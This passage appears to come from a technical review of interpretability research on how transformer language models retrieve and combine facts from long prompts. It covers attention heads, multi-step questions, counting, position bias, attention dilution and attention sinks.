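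| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The softmax makes "Italy" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as either of the others. A network could test whether a number is divisible by 6 in the same way. It would add one point if the number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then answer "yes" if the total is above 1.5.

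Some subject heads promote facts that are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The selection process that Geva and colleagues described, which picks out a single fact, therefore happens partly in the final sum, where irrelevant facts get less support.

The published "John and Mary" circuit leaves out any support for names in general, because that support cancels out in the logit difference between the two names.

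The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of short prompts. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues warn that crediting a head's effect to the token it reads from may mislead in long prompts, where that token may hold information from elsewhere.

### Mental arithmetic

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how little communication between positions a model needs to add numbers. They mainly used Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and prompts such as "42 + 20 + 15 =", which the model has to answer immediately. They restricted the model in three stages:

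1. In layers 0 to 14, no position learns which numbers stand elsewhere. The researchers replace each position's vector after layer 14 with its average over prompts that have the same token there but different numbers in the other places. The vector at "20" can still represent 20 and its role as the second number in a sum, but nothing about 42 or 15.
2. In layers 15 and 16, only the last position may read from the others.
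3. From layer 17 onwards, the last position works alone.

Every position could still attend to the first token, an attention sink, because blocking it ruined performance.

The restricted model solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. Accuracy collapsed if the first stage lasted one layer longer or the second had only one layer. Five of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 were enough for 95.5% accuracy, and three of these attended to the first, second and third number respectively.

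These heads behaved very similarly in the full model, and blocking the last position from reading the numbers in just layer 15 sharply reduced that model's accuracy on every task. This is good evidence that Llama collects the separate numbers normally, not only when restricted, although it could also keep a running total at an earlier token.

The same restrictions gave very different results on other problems:

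| Problem | Accuracy of full model | Share of these answers the restricted model kept |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Story about two people's cookies, to be added | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python program that adds two numbers | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The low score for A − B + C is probably due to the model's own unreliable method, since Llama-3.1-8B solves 97.7% of these problems and its restricted version still solves 96.7% of them.

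The failure on the story matters more for long prompts, because Lena's prices are also given in a story. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that understanding language or code requires additional components. Information about the numbers may normally move between positions in earlier layers, or pass through words such as "cookies". But the researchers kept the layer settings they had found for plain sums, so a longer transfer stage might be enough. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model stores partial totals.

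The result also depends on how the researchers remove information. They tried four simpler ways of making tokens wait, including copying the token embeddings straight to layer 15 and letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. With all four, the share of answers kept fell to zero. Someone using only these methods would have concluded that addition requires communication in the early layers.

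Restricted versions of two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, had seven or eight transfer layers and kept only 44% to 79% of correct answers to two-number problems. The method also requires each number to be a single token, so it can't yet be used on Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into digits.

### Gathering an option before choosing it

Multiple-choice questions give a clearer case of combining information at an intermediate token. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes two kinds of attention head that work in sequence in Llama-3.1-8B. A "gather" head in layer 16 collects information from the words of each option at the line break that ends it. An "aggregate" head in layer 17 then attends from the last position to these line breaks, most strongly to the one after the right option. The last position can therefore compare four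 vectors instead of attending to every word.

Switching off either head reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. But the researchers had already removed all layers after 17 and all the other heads in layers 16 and 17, so no backup could take over. In the intact model, accuracy at looking up one of 20 keys in a list fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

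They then used the look-up task to find more heads of this kind and switched them off in the intact model:

| Heads switched off | MMLU | Arithmetic word problems | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 27.3% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 21.7% | 67.1% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 9.4% | 64.8% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 7.8% | 64.4% |

The knowledge tests score the full text of each answer, so the model doesn't have to match an answer to its letter. The format can affect the results even when the questions stay the same. On a set of science questions, switching off 20 attention heads lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 49.3% in a chat format, but only from 54.9% to 47.3% in the standard format.

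The look-up task also selects heads that only fetch a value, so the drop on word problems doesn't show that the model adds prices at intermediate tokens. The evidence for intermediate summaries is strongest for multiple-choice questions. When Bick and colleagues restricted the gather heads in the pruned model to reading within an option and the aggregate heads to reading the line breaks, MMLU accuracy stayed the same. But each of these summaries covers a few neighbouring words, and the question comes first, which makes the task much easier than combining facts from distant pages before the question is given.

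### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first find John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used such questions to study where each step happens in six Llama and Pythia models. They discarded questions that a model could still answer with "Imagine" or "the performer of" removed, because it might have guessed the answer from a familiar association.

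They identified the entity in a vector by inserting the vector into an unrelated prompt that elicits descriptions of people and things. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the vector as containing him. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Number of layers | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at last position | Ono at last position |
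|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers find Lennon at "Imagine", middle layers carry information about him to the last position, and later layers find Ono there.

This order could explain why a model fails even when it knows both facts. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact that one layer can look up may be unavailable in the next. Suppose only layers 5 to 14 can supply Lennon's spouse. If the model identifies Lennon in layer 8, it has six layers left to find Ono, but if it identifies him in layer 16, it has none.

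To test this, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same position, then ran the model from there so that it could use the early layers again. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the models had answered incorrectly despite having learned both facts.

Those figures are an upper limit on what the method could correct, because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Choosing one pair in advance and trying it on new questions would be a stricter test. The first step also doesn't consistently happen later when the model fails. In LLaMA 3 8B, Lennon's equivalent appeared in layer 11.9 on average in failures, three layers later than in successes, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

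In all three of the table's Llama models, Ono appeared at the last position earlier, on average, than Lennon. These averages cover different sets of questions, and the decoding method misses many entities, so they don't disprove the proposed order. But the last position may sometimes read a fact about Lennon directly from "Imagine" without first representing Lennon. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) re-examines the assumption that each step has its own layers. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity even after the model has retrieved it.

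Training experiments support the idea that the second step needs the bridge entity in a usable form. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on invented facts and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built models that run through their layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second run as a token embedding, the form in which a model normally receives words. Two of three versions answered almost every question when trained to predict only the answer. When these two versions were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined, although they could still recall both facts. Adding layers or running through them twice therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns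 to connect the steps.

### Chains of facts in newer models

The 2024 results came from models that are now old, and newer models can follow longer chains when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested whether DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, could follow one chain of facts among 16 misleading chains with the same relations.

| Where the facts are | Results |
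|---|---|
| In the prompt, under invented names | At least 94% up to three steps; at six steps, 29% for Kimi and chance level for the other two |
| In memory only | 37% to 64% at two steps; at most 12% from four steps |
| In the prompt, under real names | 36% to 71% at six steps |

The models had learned every fact they had to recall from memory, so their difficulty was in connecting the facts. Success at combining facts in the prompt is evidently a poor guide to success at combining remembered ones, and it may not even carry over to facts with a different structure. On synthetic graphs, the same models named a neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

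*Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can reliably follow five or six look-ups without writing out their reasoning. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general text and found that none was reliable at a simple two-step task. The prompt gave three people's birth years, linked three others to them by "born in the same year", and asked for the birth year of one of those three others. The best transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of that advantage.

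These models differ in size, training and test format, so we can't tell from these results which difference matters most. Sanford and colleagues proved that a few layers can be enough for a long chain of look-ups, but ordinary training may not produce the necessary circuit even in a suitable architecture.

### Counting from the prompt or from a written list

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared immediate answers with written reasoning on a task that requires many facts. They scattered up to 20 short records about cities through essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked how many there were. Without reasoning, median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with 20, even in the shortest texts. Reasoning improved average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

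The two modes retrieve the records differently. When the model answers immediately, some heads at the last position spread their attention over many records at once, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. They score it by

$$B_h = \frac{M_h\, e^{H_h}}{N},$$

where $M_h$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the $N$ records, and $e^{H_h}$ is the effective number of records among which it divides that attention. A head that gives each of four records 0.15 of its attention scores 0.6. If it gives the whole 0.6 to one record, it scores only 0.15.

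When the model reasons, it lists the records one by one. Just before it writes each record, other heads attend mainly to the next record in the prompt. The researchers call this targeted retrieval and score it by the share of attention on that record.

They switched off the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B and compared the damage with that from switching off random heads in the same layers. They switched off 32 broad or 128 targeted heads in Qwen, and six broad or six targeted heads in Gemma.

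| Effect of switching heads off | Selected heads, Qwen | Random heads, Qwen | Selected heads, Gemma | Random heads, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer: average change in the count, relative to the true count | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Reasoning: rise in failures to find the next record | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |
| Reasoning: rise in wrong final counts | 100 points | 36.7 points | 100 points | 56.7 points |

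The next-record test gives the clearest evidence that these heads have a special role. Removing random heads also made many final counts wrong, perhaps because the heads stayed off for the rest of the reasoning and small disturbances could accumulate.

The model's progress is also easier to read from a list it has written than from the records in the prompt. In Qwen, a simple classifier could identify an item's place among ten from its vector 98% of the time when the model wrote the list while reasoning, compared with 46% for records in the prompt when the model answered immediately. The vectors for each place formed tight, separate clusters during reasoning but overlapped in the prompt. However, the written lists were numbered, so part of the difference may reflect those numbers.

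A second experiment avoided this problem by using unnumbered lists. The researchers copied the vectors at a later item, such as the sixth, into the position of the item before it. If these vectors track the model's progress, the model should skip the sixth record and write the seventh next. Qwen skipped a record this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, and the models almost always continued correctly from there. When the researchers copied in the item's own vectors instead, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so twice. The vectors also contain information about the city, so the model may be looking for "the record after Lisbon" rather than relying only on a count.

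Once the list is complete, the model seems to count from the list rather than the prompt. Zeroing the vectors of the records in the prompt left accuracy unchanged at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while zeroing those of the reasoning reduced it to 1% and 15%. The first result partly controls for damage caused by zeroing itself.

A model that writes out its steps can make an error at each one. If it has an independent 2% chance of missing each record, it will list 10 records correctly 82% of the time and 20 records 67% of the time. Longer prompts make each retrieval harder, which fits the finding that reasoning also became less accurate when many records were spread over a long text.

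### Dependence between reasoning sentences

Most written reasoning has a less obvious structure than a list of records, because it also contains plans, calculations, doubts and corrections. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used three methods to find which sentences later text depends on. It examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems, all written by DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen, a 14-billion-parameter model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

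1. Resampling: let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence, keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, and measure how the final answers change.
2. Attention: find heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and see which sentences these are.
3. Suppression: block all later tokens from attending to a sentence, as in attention knockout, and measure how the predictions of each later sentence change.

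Resampling ranked sentences that set a plan or express doubt above those that carry out a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, ranks calculations highest. The two results are compatible. If the model has written "I need to add the three prices", it will probably go on to write "4 + 7 = 11" whichever sentence comes next. The calculation brings the model closer to an answer that the plan had already made likely.

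The attention method also gave higher scores to sentences involving planning, doubt or checks of earlier work. But the methods agreed only modestly on individual sentences. The average rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for attention and 0.20 for suppression. For sentences fewer than five apart, the correlation between suppression and resampling rose to 0.34.

Some disagreement is expected, because resampling lets a changed sentence alter everything the model writes afterwards, while suppression keeps the text fixed. If a later sentence repeats "the subtotal is 11", blocking the original calculation may have little effect. A sentence can be important to how the reasoning developed even if the model no longer uses it to produce the final answer. With only 20 solutions and one main model, the general finding that plans tend to matter more is better supported than any ranking of particular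 sentences.

### Matching the task to the route

Small changes to the question about Lena can favour different ways of combining the facts. To add up her spending, the model can fetch the facts in any order, so the last position can collect them together. If the question refers to her as "the person who booked the room", the model has to identify her before it can fetch her prices. Counting all her purchases over forty pages may require only one kind of look-up, but the model has to repeat it so many times that listing the purchases is safer.

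Each route also has a different limit. Adding at the last position becomes unreliable when many similar contributions are hard to tell apart. An intermediate summary helps only if it kept the detail needed to answer the later question. A chain of look-ups works only if each result arrives where later layers can use it, and a written solution works only if every retrieval succeeds. A short sum of three numbers tests only a mild form of the first limit. To predict how a model will handle a long report, researchers should test the same kind of dependency with a similar number of facts, and with written reasoning on or off to match how the model will be used.

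## Diagnosing why a fact in the prompt goes unused

An email thread of 50,000 tokens mentions once that the meeting with Lena is on Thursday, but a model asked for the day answers "Tuesday". The model may never have encoded the day in a usable form, or it may not have attended to the sentence. A competing passage, such as one about a meeting with Lena's brother on Tuesday, may have had more influence on the answer. Or the day may have reached the last position without affecting the answer.

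| Fault | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The day was never encoded | Cut the prompt straight after the sentence and ask the question there | The answer is still wrong |
| Attention missed the sentence | Raise the retrieval heads' attention scores for the sentence | The answer becomes "Thursday" |
| A competing passage won | Block attention to the rival passage, then to an unrelated one of the same length | Only blocking the rival restores "Thursday" |
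| The day arrived but had no effect | Copy the last position's vector, after the retrieval layers, into a prompt that mentions no days | The second prompt now yields "Thursday" |

Because of the causal mask, the sentence has the same vectors in the cut prompt as in the full one. If the model answers the cut prompt correctly, it had encoded the day well enough to answer. A wrong answer is less informative, because the rival passage may come earlier in the thread and so still be in the cut prompt.

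Raising the attention scores can help both when the model missed the sentence and when a rival outweighed it, so that test doesn't distinguish the two causes. Blocking attention to the rival does distinguish them, and blocking an unrelated passage checks whether removing any competitor for attention would have helped.

Shan and colleagues followed a similar sequence in their counting task. They switched off the heads that read the records, replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length, restored the records' vectors, and altered the count information at the last position. The results suggest that the records' vectors hold a running index, which the heads pass to the last position.

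### The middle of the prompt

The best-known evidence that models fail to use facts in their prompts comes from models that are now old. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and other models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy usually followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst score was below 56.1%.

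In a simpler task, the models had to return the value paired with one key in a list of up to 300 random keys and values. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in the list. The GPT model scored 100% when Liu and colleagues gave the key before the list as well as after it, which lets the model compare each listed key with the requested one as it reads. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, so the two curves may have different causes.

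The curve also varies between models. The smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the prompt, while the two larger ones showed the U shape. *HELMET* (2024) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the prompt. In long prompts, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

Training can remove much of a model's tendency to miss information in the middle of a long prompt. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments of texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so that any position could hold the answer. The resulting model missed much less information in the middle, although its architecture had not changed.

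### Harder tests of newer models

Recent models can still fail to use evidence that is easy to find. *MemTrace* (2026) tests memory of long histories, with some questions that compare states over time or contain a false premise. It analyzed 279 cases in which a simple search program could find the evidence. With the history in the prompt, Qwen3.5-35B failed to use that evidence in 83% of these cases, GPT-5-nano in 81% and Gemini-3-Flash in 80%. Supplying the evidence directly corrected about four fifths of the failures.

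The analysis concentrated on hard questions, including some that every system had failed, so these percentages are not typical error rates. The largest models may do better, because GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3-Flash are small versions of their families. A separate program did the searching, so the results don't show that the models' own attention reached the evidence. The results could reflect any of the four faults, although the recoveries suggest that the models could usually reason from the evidence once it was isolated.

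*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) comes closer to isolating the last fault. Five models could retrieve all the relevant information from long prompts, yet their performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as the prompts grew. Performance fell by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question, and longer prompts lowered it even without distracting content. Distance from the evidence and distracting content therefore can't fully explain the loss.

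A model that can recite a passage on request may still retrieve less of it while solving a problem, so even this experiment doesn't prove that the model retrieved the evidence when it needed it. The paper proposes asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem. This could help in either case, because it makes retrieval a separate step and leaves the model a short problem to solve.

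### Whether a successful probe shows that a model "knows"

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined the internal vectors of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model during such failures. The prompts contained either 100 random key-value pairs or 30 documents, with one relevant item in each prompt. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the relevant item's position in the prompt from the vector at the last token.

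In the key-value task, the probe on the best layer was almost always right, wherever the item was and even when the model's answer was wrong. With documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers at every position. Lu and colleagues describe this as "know but don't tell".

With 100 pairs, guessing would be right only 1% of the time, and the test items were not in the probe's training data. The model must therefore have matched the question to the right item and moved some information about where the item was to the last position. This is good evidence that attention did not miss the item altogether. If a probe is right on 95% of prompts and the model on 60%, the probe succeeds and the model fails on at least 35% of prompts.

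But the probe finds the item's place rather than its content, a difference that Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A vector could indicate "pair 47" without holding any of the long random value that the model has to write. Later heads may also be unable to use the place as precisely as a trained probe can, because the positional signal that models use for retrieval is diffuse in the middle of long lists. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, cites Hewitt and Liang in noting that probes often achieve high accuracy too easily when vectors have many dimensions.

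Request-patching would be a stricter test. A researcher could copy the vector from a failed run into a run on a list with different keys and values. If the model then returned the 47th value of the new list, its later layers could use the pointer, and "the model knew where to look" would be a fair description. If it didn't, the probe would have shown only that a classifier can recover the value's place in the list.

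The probes also showed that models take more layers to locate items in the middle. In tests with 35 to 50 documents, models answered less accurately when the probe peaked at a later layer. Kongmanee found that in GPT-2, with three or five documents, the right token took more layers to become the settled prediction when the relevant document was in the middle. Late retrieval could cause errors by leaving too few layers to use the result, as with the two-step questions discussed earlier. But these are correlations, and hard documents could cause both the delay and the errors.

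### Dilution among many distractors

Attention can miss a fact simply because a long prompt contains so much else. If a needle scores $\Delta$ above each of $n$ distractors, the softmax gives it the share

$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n}.$$

With $\Delta = 10$, $e^\Delta$ is about 22,026. The needle's share is 22,026 / 23,026, or 96%, among 1,000 distractors, but only 22,026 / 122,026, or 18%, among 100,000. The table also shows what happens when the assumptions change.

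| Scores | Share among 1,000 distractors | Share among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every distractor 10 below the needle | 96% | 18% |
| One distractor equal to the needle, the others 10 below | 49% | 15% |
| Distractors 10 below on average, with a standard deviation of 2 | about 75% | about 3% |
| Every distractor 14.6 below the needle | over 99.9% | 96% |

The basic calculation assumes a single-token needle, distractors with equal scores, and a head with no attention sink. Its essential assumption is that the gap stays the same as the prompt grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, every item's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. It also shows that such limits exist in transformers with a finite vocabulary and unrestricted attention. In a small network trained on sets of up to 16 items, attention spread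 out in this way on larger sets.

The prompt length at which dilution matters depends on how much attention scores can differ. If the highest and lowest scores can differ by at most 10, no token in a prompt of a million can receive more than 2.2% of the attention. If they can differ by 20, one token can receive 99.8%. The proof therefore doesn't show that dilution causes failures at the lengths people use.

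A model can keep the needle's share of attention high by widening the gap between its score and the distractors' scores as the prompt grows. Dividing all scores by a temperature below 1 widens this gap. With 100,000 distractors, a temperature of 0.68 increases a gap of 10 to 14.6 and restores the needle's share to 96%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this with tables of cards. The best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, and the best for 32 failed at 256 or more. A temperature that decreased with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

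Sharper attention doesn't help if the scores are slightly wrong. The same paper trained a network to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16. In sets of thousands, the gaps between neighbouring priorities were smaller than the network's scoring errors, so it ranked items wrongly even when all the attention went to the top-scoring item.

Models can also limit the competition by attending only to a window or a selected set of tokens. A small share of attention may be enough to use the needle, so an attention weight of 18% alone isn't enough to conclude that dilution caused an error. If the value vectors of 100,000 distractors had random directions and the same length as the needle's, they would largely cancel. Their combined contribution would be about 0.003, compared with 0.18 from the needle, so the needle's signal would be weak but clear. Real distractors often resemble each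 other, so their vectors cancel less.

### The pull towards early tokens

A causal mask gives early tokens more ways to influence the last position. With five tokens and three layers of attention, there are 15 routes to the last position from the first token, 3 from the fourth, and 1 from the fifth, the last position itself.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues analysed networks with one attention head per layer, no MLPs and no residual stream. They multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers, much as attention rollout does, to find each token's share of the final vectors. They proved that, with a causal mask and bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. A sliding window slows this but doesn't prevent it.

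Positional encoding can pull the other way by favouring nearby tokens. If each token of distance lowers the attention score by $m$ in every layer, the combined influence after $t$ layers peaks at a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}.$$

With 32 layers, the peak is about 300 tokens back if $m = 0.1$ and about 3,200 back if $m = 0.01$. More layers move the peak towards the start of the prompt, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. Rotary encoding can have a similar but milder effect.

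To test the theory, the researchers trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight items and their labels. They put identical items in two positions and changed which one had the right label. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly. But the U-shaped curve appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions.

This suggests that the mask creates a bias towards the start, while training largely determines how that bias affects a model's behaviour. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also attributes position bias to the mask. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues did not test their account in trained language models, which have residual streams and MLPs that their proof leaves out. *HELMET* also found a preference for recent text, so the bias towards the start doesn't always dominate.

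### When different prompts become indistinguishable

Long prompts can also make vectors so similar that the model can't tell them apart. Suppose a head at the last position spreads its attention evenly over a string of ones and a single zero, and each token's value is the digit itself. The average is 0.9 with 9 ones and 0.998 with 600. A common number format, bfloat16, stores values just below 1 in steps of about 0.004, so 0.998 rounds to 1, which is the same output the head would give if the string had no zero.

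In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a related result, which they call representational collapse. When two sequences are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. The proof assumes that the influence of positional encoding fades with distance. The paper also derives a limit on how strongly each input token can affect the output, treating the attention weights as independent of the input for simplicity. This limit depends on the attention weights along all the routes from that token, so tokens with few strong routes can lose their influence, an effect called over-squashing.

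When Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, as expected if earlier tokens have more routes to the final position. In Gemma 7B, the final vectors for two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, were almost identical at about 50 digits. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

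Barbero and colleagues measured the collapse of vectors in a real model, but on extremely repetitive text. An email thread is far more varied, and its one mention of Thursday doesn't resemble the case in the proof. The result is more relevant to counting similar records or reading long tables of repeated values. Gemini's internal vectors were not measured, so its wrong answers don't show whether those vectors collapsed.

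### Why a head may need a sink

If too much mixing makes vectors alike, a head sometimes does better to move no information, which an attention sink allows. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are both small, but its keys point in a direction that matches many queries, so they act like a constant added to that token's attention score.

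In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks protect models from excessive mixing. One head in Gemma 7B attends strongly to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. To measure mixing, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. The change affected other positions much more when they removed the start marker.

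That experiment alone is open to the same objection as zeroing a vector, because a model trained with the marker may behave abnormally without it. In one of the small models they trained, removing a marker that had always come first reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero, and raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. But a model trained without a marker at the start formed sinks on whatever token came first, so sinks don't require the marker.

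Their account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters, each on texts of a different length. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, although the models predicted text about equally well.

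Barbero and colleagues tested this explanation in trained language models more thoroughly than the other structural accounts have been tested. Their evidence comes mainly from perturbations and trends that fit the prediction, so sinks may also have other functions. If a retrieval head attends mostly to the first token in a failed run, the next step is to compare its queries and keys with those in a successful prompt. Removing the sink instead could force the head to mix in irrelevant text.

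### Comparing the graphs of right and wrong answers

Attribution graphs can show how a failed answer differs from a successful one across the whole network. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied systems that search for documents and paste them into the prompt. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write out its reasoning on questions that require facts from several passages, drawn from three datasets. For each dataset, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, as judged by another language model.

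The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was spread over more tokens. The graphs for incorrect answers were more fragmented and depended more on a few central tokens. Correct answers also drew more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers drew more on early layers. Graphs from Qwen3 8B showed similar differences.

These patterns don't identify the fault. The search may not have supplied the necessary passage for some of the incorrect answers. Longer written reasoning can also produce longer paths, even if the reasoning is no better. Like the attribution graphs described earlier, the patterns can't show why the heads attended to a rival passage.

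A second experiment tested competition more directly, using 667 questions whose prompts contained both supporting and irrelevant passages. Correct answers showed more influence between the tokens of the question, especially in layers 0 to 7, while incorrect answers showed more influence from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a failure to process the question fully before adopting text that superficially fits it.

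They trained a classifier on the graphs to predict whether answers were correct. Its accuracy was 11.5% higher on average than the model's when judging its own answers. They also used the graphs to change attention weights during generation. In early layers, they multiplied weights between question tokens by 1.5 and weights involving retrieved text by 0.5. In later layers, they multiplied weights linking the question to the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

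The improvement shows that changing attention can correct some failures, but it is weak evidence for the proposed cause. The researchers tested the change on the same questions they had used to derive it, and compared it mainly with the unmodified model. They also changed three things at once, after the softmax, so the attention weights no longer had to sum to one. Testing each change separately on new questions, and comparing it with an equal change to random tokens, would show whether processing the question is the step that fails. Blocking only the irrelevant passages would show how many of the errors come from competition.
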